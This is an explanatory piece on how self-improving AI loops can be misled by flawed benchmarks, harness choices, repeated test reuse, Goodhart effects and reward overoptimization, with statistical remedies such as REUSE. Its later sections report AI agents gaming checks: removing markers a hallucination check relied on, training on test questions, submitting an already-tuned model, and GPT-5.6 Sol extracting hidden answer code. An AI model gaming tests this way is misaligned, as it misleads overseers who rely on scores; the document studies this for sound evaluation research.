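OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later found that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken too, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Mathematics benchmarks can also contain errors, even though their answers seem easier to check. The research institute Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics, and published the new version of the hardest tier as *FrontierMath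 Tier 4 (v2)* in June 2026.

### The program around the model

A benchmark also needs a harness, the program that presents tasks to the model, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed for its models.

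Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

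A loop choosing among these six settings would promote "max" with one harness and "high" with the other. "None" clearly beats "low" with the Standard harness but scores slightly lower than it with the other.

In July, OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of the time threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

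OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings that customers use. It benefits from the higher scores, but its argument is sound for a promotion decision, because the true gain depends on how the system will run. ARC Prize instead wants a common interface so that it can compare models from different companies fairly. Both purposes require testing the candidate and the incumbent with the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the difference is 54.9 points instead of 92.1.

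A harness's effect on a score is an error only when the model is being tested. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the model fixed and improves the code around it, so in its case that effect is the real improvement. Its best SWE-bench agent was developed with one Claude model and later tested with two other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it solved 33.0%, compared with 23.0%. The gain from the new code therefore depends heavily on which model it is used with.

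### Scores near the maximum

With the Provider Adapter, all six of Astra's settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the leading systems solve nearly everything in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as reaching the ceiling of three benchmarks, with 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

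A saturated test can't rank candidates well because too few tasks separate them. Suppose a candidate fails half as often as the incumbent. If the incumbent solves 60% of 500 tasks, it fails 200, and the candidate should solve about 100 more, which is easy to detect. If the incumbent solves 98%, it fails 10, and the candidate should solve only about five more. It might solve seven of those ten and fail two that the incumbent solved. Two equally good systems that differed on nine tasks would produce a split at least that favourable to the candidate about 9% of the time.

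Two candidates that both score 100% on a benchmark can still differ greatly on harder tasks, and repeating the test would not reveal the difference. A benchmark that is far too hard can also hide a real improvement, because the better candidate may still solve none of the tasks.

Faulty tasks make a benchmark saturate sooner. If no system could legitimately pass the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. Over the six months before the audit, the best reported score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. A loop that kept using the benchmark at that level would have had few sound tasks left to learn from, and it might have favoured candidates that had memorised more answers. Someone therefore has to keep supplying harder tasks, and scores on the new tasks can't be compared with earlier scores unless the old systems are also tested on them.

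### Lost abilities, cost and safety

A total score can stay the same while the abilities behind it change. If a candidate solves 25 tasks that the incumbent failed but fails 25 others that the incumbent solved, the measured gain is zero. A loop that already gives both systems the same tasks can list these losses without further testing. It can't list losses in subjects that the benchmark leaves out, and the three general tests that Chen and colleagues used contained nothing on subjects such as programming or writing.

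Most scores also leave out cost. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements was to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. That raises the success rate but multiplies the price of each answer, so whether to adopt it depends on what a solved task is worth. But a higher score doesn't always cost more. With the Standard harness, Astra's run at maximum reasoning cost $26,098, while the run without reasoning cost $49,791 and scored 27.5 points lower.

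A bad change can raise a model's safety score. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests but be useless. In their trials on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests. They also rejected methods that made a model more likely to recognise that it was being tested, since it might then behave well only during tests.

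These checks are separate conditions, so a high score can't make up for failing one. But Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. They suggest training a model on the record of earlier generations to predict which failures the next one will have.

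## Choosing many times on the same benchmark

A standard error estimates how much one score or one comparison could vary by chance. A loop makes hundreds of comparisons on the same tasks and keeps the changes that score better, as Karpathy's agent did when it judged 700 experiments by their loss on held-out text. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways in which this repeated selection produces false promotions.

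Picking the highest-scoring of several candidates favours the lucky ones, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose eight candidates are all as good as the incumbent, and each score has an independent standard error of 2.2 points. The highest of the eight scores will be 3.1 points too high on average.

Testing over many rounds makes it more likely that a useless change will pass by luck. A test that wrongly passes a useless change 5% of the time has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 useless changes.

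Adaptive overfitting comes from using earlier results on a benchmark to design later candidates for the same benchmark. If 101 candidates answer 500 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the luckiest will score about 56%. Someone who knows all 101 scores can do much better by reversing every answer of the candidates that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote on each question. The combined candidate will score about 64% on this benchmark but 50% on new questions. Each score contains a little information about the correct answers, and the vote combines it. A training loop can do the same, less efficiently, by accumulating small edits that each happened to score well.

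Using new tasks in every round would prevent adaptive overfitting but not the other two errors. The usual statistical corrections for multiple tests address those two by allowing for the number of candidates and rounds. They don't correct for adaptive overfitting, because they assume that nobody used the test set to design the candidates.

### A loop in which nothing improves

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate the effect of luck alone. Their hypothetical loop scores the starting system once, then scores 99 proposals and promotes each one that beats the incumbent's score. All 100 systems are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and come from the same distribution.

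A proposal wins promotion only if its score is the highest so far. The first proposal has one of two scores, so its chance is 1/2. The second has one of three, so its chance is 1/3, and so on:

expected promotions = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The loop ends with the system that had the highest of the 100 scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that score is on average 2.51 standard errors above the true value. With 500 tasks and a success rate of 60%, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the measured gain averages 5.5 points.

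| Useless proposals scored | Expected promotions | Average reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 4.4 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 7.1 points |

A graph of this loop's best score would look like one from ordinary research, with quick early progress followed by diminishing returns. The best score never falls, and nearly half of the promotions come from the first nine proposals. However, the average gain in an audit on new tasks would be zero.

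Chen, Zhu and Zheng offer this as a reference point, not a prediction, because the candidates in a real loop are tested on the same tasks, which makes their errors correlated. If the errors were identical, the loop would promote nothing. If any two of the systems instead differ on 10% of the 500 tasks, the part of the error they don't share is only about 1 point, and the average reported gain falls to 2.5 points. The expected number of promotions stays at 4.2, since it depends only on the order of the scores.

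For training changes, seed variation of 2 points would bring the unshared error back to about 2.2 points. A model with a lucky seed may really answer more questions correctly, and a company could deploy that model. But a team that keeps only the training change and trains again with a new seed will lose that advantage.

Real loops can also differ from the calculation. Requiring a minimum margin reduces the number of promotions, and a proposer that learns from earlier scores can produce a larger false gain, as the coin-tossing example shows.

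Published systems show some evidence of this kind of luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite Athanor, a system for automated research on training. Its developers evaluated 23 of its best candidates again with new seeds, and in 19 cases the first result was higher than the average of the later ones. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 3 times in 1,000. Developers can measure the false gain of their own loop directly by running it with shuffled scores or with proposals that cannot help.

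### Letting the proposer learn less from the test

The simplest protection is to audit the final system on tasks that the loop never used. This works only once, because if the developers change the loop in response to the audit, those tasks have influenced the search and a second audit on them is no longer independent.

Two methods from 2015 let people reuse hidden data more safely. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout divides the data into an open set, which the proposer can study freely, and a hidden one. For each candidate, a program takes these steps:

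1. It scores the candidate on both sets.
2. If the two scores agree to within a threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the score from the open set.
3. If they differ by more than that, it returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

As long as scores on the open set are close to those on the hidden set, the proposer gets almost no information about the hidden set. It uses up the budget only when it has started to overfit. The noise makes it hard to work out how any single hidden example affected an answer. This idea comes from methods for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's personal data.

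The Ladder, by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, was made for competition leaderboards and is simpler:

1. The organisers score a new candidate on hidden data.
2. They compare the result with the best score published so far.
3. If the candidate is better by more than a fixed step, they publish its score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise they return the old best score.

With a step of one point and a best score so far of 60%, a candidate that scores 60.7% gets the answer 60%, and one that scores 61.4% gets 61%. This would mostly prevent the coin-tossing trick, because once a lucky candidate has set the best score, nearly all the others get the same answer whether they scored above or below 50%, and nobody can tell which ones to reverse.

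Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use an even stricter version that returns only one bit, which is whether the candidate beat the best so far. It is easy to see why this protects the test, because the possible sequences of answers can be counted. Each sequence leads the proposer to one particular final candidate, so if there are N sequences, there are at most N possible outcomes, and all of them are settled before anyone looks at the test data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them has a measured score within this margin of its true score:

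margin = √(ln(2N / δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of test examples. Bertran and colleagues give figures for 5,000 examples, at most 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, with 95% confidence over the whole run. At the first improvement there is only one possible history, and the margin is 2.4 points. By the seventh there are about 14 million, but the margin is still only 4.7 points because it depends on the logarithm of N.

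### REUSE and its error budget

Sun and colleagues apply the same counting to promotion decisions. Their method, REUSE, uses one evaluation set for the entire run. The proposer can use separate development data without limit, but the only information it gets from the evaluation set is which candidate, if any, was promoted in each round.

REUSE compares a candidate with the incumbent using a paired sign test, which treats each task that only one of them passes as a coin toss. The candidate qualifies if the probability of getting at least as many wins by chance is low enough. If several candidates qualify, the one with the largest measured gain replaces the incumbent.

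How low is low enough depends on an error budget. Suppose each round has K candidates, and p promotions have occurred before round t. Those promotions could have fallen in different rounds, and any of the K candidates could have won each time. The number of possible histories is therefore

H = (ways to choose p of the t − 1 earlier rounds) × K^p.

If α is the total chance of error that the user accepts, each comparison gets the allowance

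δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × H × K].

The factor K accounts for the choice among candidates within a round, t(t + 1) for repeated testing, and H for adaptation to earlier decisions. The factor (p + 1)(p + 2) divides the budget among the possible numbers of promotions. The allowances for all possible comparisons add up to at most α. With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a true improvement.

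REUSE uses half of each allowance for the sign test and the other half for a cautious estimate of the size of the gain. It adds up these estimates to get a minimum for the total improvement since the start.

The number of wins required rises quickly. In a single comparison, 33 wins out of 50 were fairly strong evidence, but in the first round, with eight candidates, a candidate would need 37. In round 100, after three promotions, even 50 wins out of 50 would not be enough.

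Sun and colleagues give a formula for the smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect. If the two systems differ on a share d of the tasks, it is about

√(2 × d × ln(2 / δ) / n).

The table applies it to systems that differ on 10% of the tasks, with eight candidates per round.

| Test tasks | Round 1 | Round 100, no promotions yet | Round 100, three promotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.3 points | 7.9 points | impossible |
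| 2,000 | 2.7 points | 4.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 1.8 points | 2.7 points |

With 500 tasks, the formula in the last column requires a gain of 12 points, but a candidate whose results differ from the incumbent's on 10% of tasks can gain at most 10. Improvements usually get smaller as a system gets better, so the rule becomes harder to meet.

A cleverer division of the budget would probably not help much. Sun and colleagues prove that a broad class of threshold rules needs a similar increase to be safe against every possible proposer. Their proof constructs a proposer that attaches a meaningless quirk to each candidate and uses only the promotion decisions to find which quirks happen to score well on the test set. It then combines those quirks, as in the coin-tossing trick, into a candidate with no real gain. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't cover every rule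 for pass/fail tasks. A language model that proposes sensible changes is also unlikely to behave like this proposer.

### What happened in live runs

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a small classification task, in which a program predicts from terrain and soil data whether a patch of land has one particular type of forest cover. In each round, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed up to eight changes to the program's settings. They did 30 runs of 200 rounds each for every combination of method and test set size. They audited promotions on a separate set of 50,000 examples, which no method used, and counted a promotion as false if it showed no gain there.

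| Promotion rule | False promotions in 30 runs, 2,000 test items | Final gain | False promotions in 30 runs, 10,000 test items | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of K: promote the highest score | 75 | 7.04 points | 71 | 7.19 points |
| Modelled on AlphaEvolve | 89 | 6.72 points | 59 | 6.85 points |
| Modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine | 34 | 3.89 points | 18 | 4.03 points |
| Paired test at 5% each time | 4 | 6.45 points | 3 | 7.23 points |
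| Error split equally over all comparisons | 0 | 2.35 points | 0 | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 points | 0 | 7.19 points |

With 2,000 items, almost one in five best-of-K promotions was false. REUSE made no false promotions, so its users can trust each one. It finished with practically the same gain, using 3.2 promotions per run instead of 13. But its final gains varied about three times as much between runs, so best-of-K was the more dependable way to get a good final system.

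The fourth and fifth rules are simplified versions of two earlier proposals, PACE and SGM. PACE limits the chance of error in each decision, while SGM divides a total error budget among them. The simple paired test removed about 95% of the false promotions even though it makes no allowance for adaptation, which suggests that most of them came from ordinary noise. Splitting the budget equally over 1,600 possible comparisons was too strict for the smaller test set, where that rule averaged 1.3 promotions per run. REUSE uses more of its budget early, when large improvements are easiest to find.

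The experiment can't show how much of the result comes from the promotion rule alone, because the REUSE runs also differed in other ways. The proposer received different instructions about its feedback and could not try the same settings twice, and REUSE set a threshold for results on the development data. Each candidate also took little compute to train and was easy to score, and the test set had 2,000 items, four times as many as SWE-bench Verified.

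The guarantee holds only if the evaluation set played no part in creating the starting system, so it fails if the model saw the answers in training. It also covers only the particular model tested, and Sun and colleagues trained each set of settings with a single seed.

### Why reused benchmarks have held up

The most popular benchmarks have stayed useful for years longer than they would have if worst-case theory described normal practice. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for years. Bertran and colleagues recount that accuracy fell noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over, which is what matters for promotion decisions.

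Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Competitors could adjust their entries to the public ranking, but the final ranking used separate data. They found little sign of substantial overfitting.

One explanation is that competing models make similar mistakes, which largely cancel when the models are compared, as they did in the null loop with correlated errors. Bertran and colleagues offer another explanation, that successful training methods are easy to describe. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores but often keeps only a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and an optimizer. A list that short can contain little information about the chance features of a particular test set.

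They tested this with agents running on Claude Opus, on eight tasks that included classifying images and training a language model. An explorer agent searched for good models using validation scores. Another agent then summarised the method behind each improvement in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data alone. The fresh agent came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. With an empty summary, it reached only the level of the explorer's first attempt. For one language model, 16 tokens were enough, but performance dropped sharply at 8 tokens, when the summary lost details such as the batch size (how much data the model processes before each adjustment).

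The agents also did at least as well on all eight tasks with only the one-bit answer as with a score. This is encouraging for REUSE because it suggests that hiding the scores hurts the search very little.

To check that their method could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the explorer's result at each of these 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

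These results explain why gross overfitting is rare, but they are less informative about small gains. A 5% tolerance is 4 points for a model with 80% accuracy, which is more than most promotions gain. The formal guarantee for summaries is also very loose. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 test examples, the margin is about 20 points. Direct comparisons are more informative. In the one-bit runs on five classification tasks, scores on validation and separate data differed by at most 1.9 points, but the validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, far more than many agent benchmarks.

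The reassuring evidence and the warnings mostly concern different quantities, so they conflict less than they seem to. Recht, Roelofs and their colleagues examined scores and rankings after years of progress, while Sun and colleagues also counted individual promotions. In the best-of-K runs with 2,000 items, the test set overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points, even though almost one promotion in five was false. The useless changes evidently did little harm, and the large real improvements determined the final performance.

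A team that only wants a better final model can often reuse a large benchmark with a simple paired test and then audit the result. A team that wants to know which changes worked needs stricter control of false promotions, because these would mislead it if it applied the changes to a much larger model or gave the record of them to a forecaster.

Reusing a benchmark is most dangerous when it has few tasks and the system makes many attempts. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe the Mendel Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding agent that raised its score on the 60 tasks used in its search from 50.8% to 93.2%, a gain of 42.4 points. On two other programming benchmarks, the same agent gained 10.0 and 13.3 points. Those benchmarks contain different kinds of task, so not all of the difference is due to overfitting, but the score on the 60 tasks can't show how much is.

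## Changes that raise the score without improving the system

Gaming means raising the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It works just as well on tasks the candidate has never seen, whereas the false gains from reusing a benchmark disappear on new tasks.

Suppose a judge model grades essays, and two candidate models each score 3 points more than the current model, although neither writes better. One happened to get topics that suited it. The other writes longer essays, which the judge model scores higher. When both are tested on 50,000 new topics, the first loses nearly all of its lead. The second keeps its 3 points, and the standard error is now so small that the gain looks certain.

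The error in a measured gain therefore has two parts:

measured gain = true gain + systematic error + chance error.

More test data reduces only the chance error. Removing the systematic error requires a better scoring rule or evidence from outside the score. Gaming can also happen without intent. If the score favors length, a loop that keeps the highest-scoring changes can end up producing long essays even if none of the changes was proposed for that purpose.

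### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. A high score reflects both quality and error, so selecting for the score selects for both. If the true gains and the errors are independent, normally distributed and average zero,

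expected true gain = measured gain × V / (V + W),

where V is the variance of the true gains and W the variance of the errors. Suppose the true gains of training changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the errors one of 1 point. A change that measures 3 points better is then really better by 0.6 points on average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, because every inexact measure has it. But it also seems the easiest to deal with, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, since anyone who knows the two variances can correct for it.

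In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system outside the range where the measure was known to work. For example, among answers of 50 to 300 words, the longer ones may usually be better, so a model trained to grade them learns to favour length. Training against that grader can produce 2,000-word answers that are mostly padding. This variant is harder to anticipate because data from the ordinary range contain little sign of the problem.

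Causal Goodhart happens when a score is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it, so raising the score can leave quality unchanged. Models that understand a programming problem well may write both correct programs and helpful comments. Training a model to write more comments would raise a score that counts them, but the programs would still have the same bugs.

The fourth variant, adversarial Goodhart, requires another agent with its own goal. An agent rewarded for a model's benchmark score might put the benchmark's questions into the model's training data. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

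The variants often occur together, and how much damage they do depends on how large the errors can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how likely very large errors are.

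Suppose a benchmark usually misjudges a change by about a point, but one proposal in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds 50 points. A team that tests ten proposals has about a 1% chance of triggering the fault. A loop that tests 10,000 will almost certainly trigger it and select that proposal over every real improvement. A benchmark that has worked well for people for years can therefore fail when a machine uses it to test thousands of changes, because rare, large errors become much more likely to appear.

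### Over-optimization

Companies often train assistants using a reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes on too long.

Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. Then they optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked its score alongside the true score. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first, then peaked and fell.

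One of their two ways of optimizing was to generate n answers and keep the one the small reward model scored highest. The true score then followed

true score = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n and measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers. α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the formula gives these results:

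| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

The answer with the highest learned score among 22,000 is worse than the one with the highest among 150, even though its score is higher. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then checked it on data for up to 60,000.

Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall, because with normally distributed errors, more selection would always raise the true score, though by less than it raises the learned score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, because the optimized answers no longer resemble those the reward model learned from. Larger reward models and more labels delayed the fall. A penalty for moving away from the original model helped no more than stopping early would have. The models were too weak for adversarial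 Goodhart, and Gao and colleagues warned that the trends might not hold for more capable ones.

This experiment used another model as the ground truth, and that model may share weaknesses with the small ones. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in a method that trains directly on people's preferences, without a reward model.

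In a real loop, only the learned score is available, and it looks good throughout, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. One remedy is to collect new judgments as the system changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that, in the reinforcement-learning version, doing this in k rounds should raise the final true score by β × d × ln k, if the constants stay the same between rounds. The new judgments cover the kinds of answer that training has moved towards, but they don't remove regressional Goodhart, which doesn't depend on that movement.

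### LM2LM: a proposer trained against a forecaster

A research world model, which forecasts the result of an experiment, can also serve as the reward in training. Lin, Wang and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* with LM2LM, a method that trains a language model to propose better training changes.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every proposal, and a typical set-up would need 25,600 of them. At 45 chip-hours for each real training run, that would take more than a million chip-hours and cost over $16 million. LM2LM replaces most of the runs with forecasts:

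1. The researchers run 100 real experiments and put the records in the forecaster's prompt.
2. The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, writes eight proposals for each research situation. The forecaster, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, predicts their gains, and training makes the highly rated kinds of proposal more likely.
3. At three points during training, another model implements the current proposer's top-rated proposals, and the researchers run them for real.
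4. The results go into the forecaster's prompt, and training continues.

The reason for the third step is an equation:

average real gain = average predicted gain + bias.

The bias is the average real gain minus the average predicted gain, so it is negative when the forecaster is too optimistic. Training raises the predicted gain without accounting for the bias. If the average prediction rises from 1 to 3 while the bias falls from 0 to −2.5, the average real gain drops from 1 to 0.5, even though training appears to be going well. Running the top-rated proposals measures the bias where training will next rely on the forecasts most.

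The researchers tested the proposer on ten tasks it had not trained on. Each method made four proposals in each of 78 research situations, and the researchers measured the gains with real training runs. The table gives average gains in thousandths of a bit per byte for ordinary language models and in hundredths of a nat per token (another unit of loss) for diffusion models.

| Proposer | Ordinary models, 60 situations | Diffusion models, 18 situations |
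|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.94 | −4.18 |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.51 | 1.98 |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 experiment records | 6.15 | 4.94 |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained with LM2LM | 17.06 | 7.10 |

The much smaller Qwen model proposed better changes on average than the model whose forecasts were used to train it. On ordinary language models, however, it beat GPT-6-sol in only 34 of 60 situations (56.7%). Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 18% of the time. Roughly four-fifths of its total gain on these models came from the 12 situations involving Qwen3 models. Without them, its average was 4.42, against 3.09 for the best alternative. On Nanochat, its proposals made the model slightly worse on average.

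In a separate run that excluded all Qwen3 experiments, the proposer still averaged 53.72 on Qwen3 models, compared with 20.19 for GPT-6-sol, so having seen similar records doesn't fully explain the Qwen3 result. Overall, LM2LM produces much larger gains in some settings and none in others. Even after training, 39.2% of its proposals for ordinary language models were harmful, so a loop would still have to test each one.

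Lin and colleagues calculated a 33% saving by comparing the $40,100 cost of the data for LM2LM with the $60,000 cost of the 300 records for GPT-6-sol. With reinforcement learning included, LM2LM cost $56,100, which reduces the saving to about 6%.

The most important result for self-improvement comes from a version in which the forecaster kept its first 100 records throughout. Early in training, it ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly. After 128 steps, it ranked only 37% correctly, which is worse than chance, while the forecaster with updated records still ranked 61% correctly. This probably happened because training filled the proposer's output with ideas that the forecaster overrated, so a high forecast became a sign of a large error. This can happen even if the proposer doesn't understand the forecaster.

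For example, one proposed change to Nanochat altered how much text is processed before each adjustment. The first records contained no example of this change, and the forecaster rated it up to +1.25 on the reward scale, though its real value was about −1.46. With fixed records, the share of Nanochat proposals containing the change rose from about 30% to 79%. In the version with updated records, the researchers ran seven proposals that contained it, and five made the model worse. The forecaster's rating then fell to −1.66, and the change's share of proposals eventually fell to 8%.

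### Agents that take shortcuts

LM2LM's proposer could only write proposals. An agent that can edit files, search the web and run code has more ways to raise a score.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for ways to reduce hallucination, such as an agent's false claim that it had run a tool. A check hidden from the agents relied on markers in their output. One agent got a high score by removing the markers, which disabled the check without solving the problem. Another agent in the same search earned its score without tampering with the check, but someone comparing only the scores would have had no reason to prefer it.

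*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents make such changes when their task is to train a model. Each agent received one of four small base models, one of seven benchmarks and ten hours on one H100 chip. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The agents had web access and could choose their own methods, but they were not allowed to train on the test questions or submit a different model. A judge model read their code and data afterwards, and a run that broke these rules received the untrained model's score.

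In an extended set of runs, the judge model flagged 23 cases of contamination (test material in the training data) across five agents. Some agents loaded the test questions and trained on them. Others copied questions into data they described as synthetic, or studied which questions the model had failed and wrote training examples to match. After several failed attempts at training, one agent submitted a model that the model's developer had already trained to follow instructions.

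Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 23.2%, and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding shortcuts. Their results support this only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags.

Some violations may have been mistakes. One benchmark's test questions are in a file labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used them. It also generated data with a forbidden service, hours after noting the restriction. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see by then. Intent doesn't matter for a promotion decision, because even an accidental violation makes the score wrong.

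Gains within the rules can also be misleading. The base models averaged 7.5% without examples, partly because they gave answers in the wrong format. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised this to 18.1% without any training. An agent can therefore achieve most of the gain from 7.5% to 23.2% by teaching the model how to present its answers. Users benefit from that, but it doesn't show that the model has learned more mathematics or science.

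Cheating can also make it impossible to say how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task ruled out as cheating. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer.

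| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

All three ways of scoring the cheating attempts have a problem. Counting them as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Excluding them removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

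Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as for Claude Opus 4.6. A loop choosing between the two models would rate them about equal under one rule and rate Sol more than twenty times higher under another. More tasks of the same kind would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle which rule to use.

### Defences and their limits

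Sealing the test so that the proposer cannot read it prevents the simplest form of contamination. The agents in PostTrainBench could train on the test questions because the questions were public. But sealing does not change the scoring rule. If the rule rewards long essays, it still does so when the essay topics are hidden. Sealing also fails when the candidate produces the evidence that the evaluator relies on. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not read the hallucination check, but they could change the output it examined. Sol's test suite was also hidden, but the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about it.

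Running the top-rated candidates for real, as LM2LM does, corrects a forecaster where its errors would do the most harm. But the correction takes time, and the harmful Nanochat change kept spreading for about eight more steps after the first real runs. Good ideas with low forecasts don't benefit, because they still never get run.

It also matters which proposals are run. With the same total of 200 real runs, picking proposals at random during training lowered the average gain on ordinary language models from 17.06 to 10.84. One random pick helped on its training task, and the forecaster then overestimated its benefit elsewhere. That change grew to 53% of the proposals for one family of test models and made those models worse on average. Even a real run measures only the loss of a fairly small model, so it can't show whether a change that lowers loss also makes the model more useful.

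Using several unlike measures makes gaming harder, because a trick that works on one may fail on another. Anthropic's automated researchers received a combined score of zero if any benchmark failed to improve. Another check is to test the finished agent on a benchmark that wasn't used to develop it. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The agent it developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original. Tricks specific to one benchmark would not have carried over, so at least part of the improvement was general.

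But both of those benchmarks test programming, so they can share blind spots. Three judge models that accept the same confident wrong answer are hardly better than one. Manheim and Garrabrant also note that using several measures leads to dynamics similar to those of using one. Once a loop combines the measures into a single decision, it optimizes the combination, including any weakness they share.

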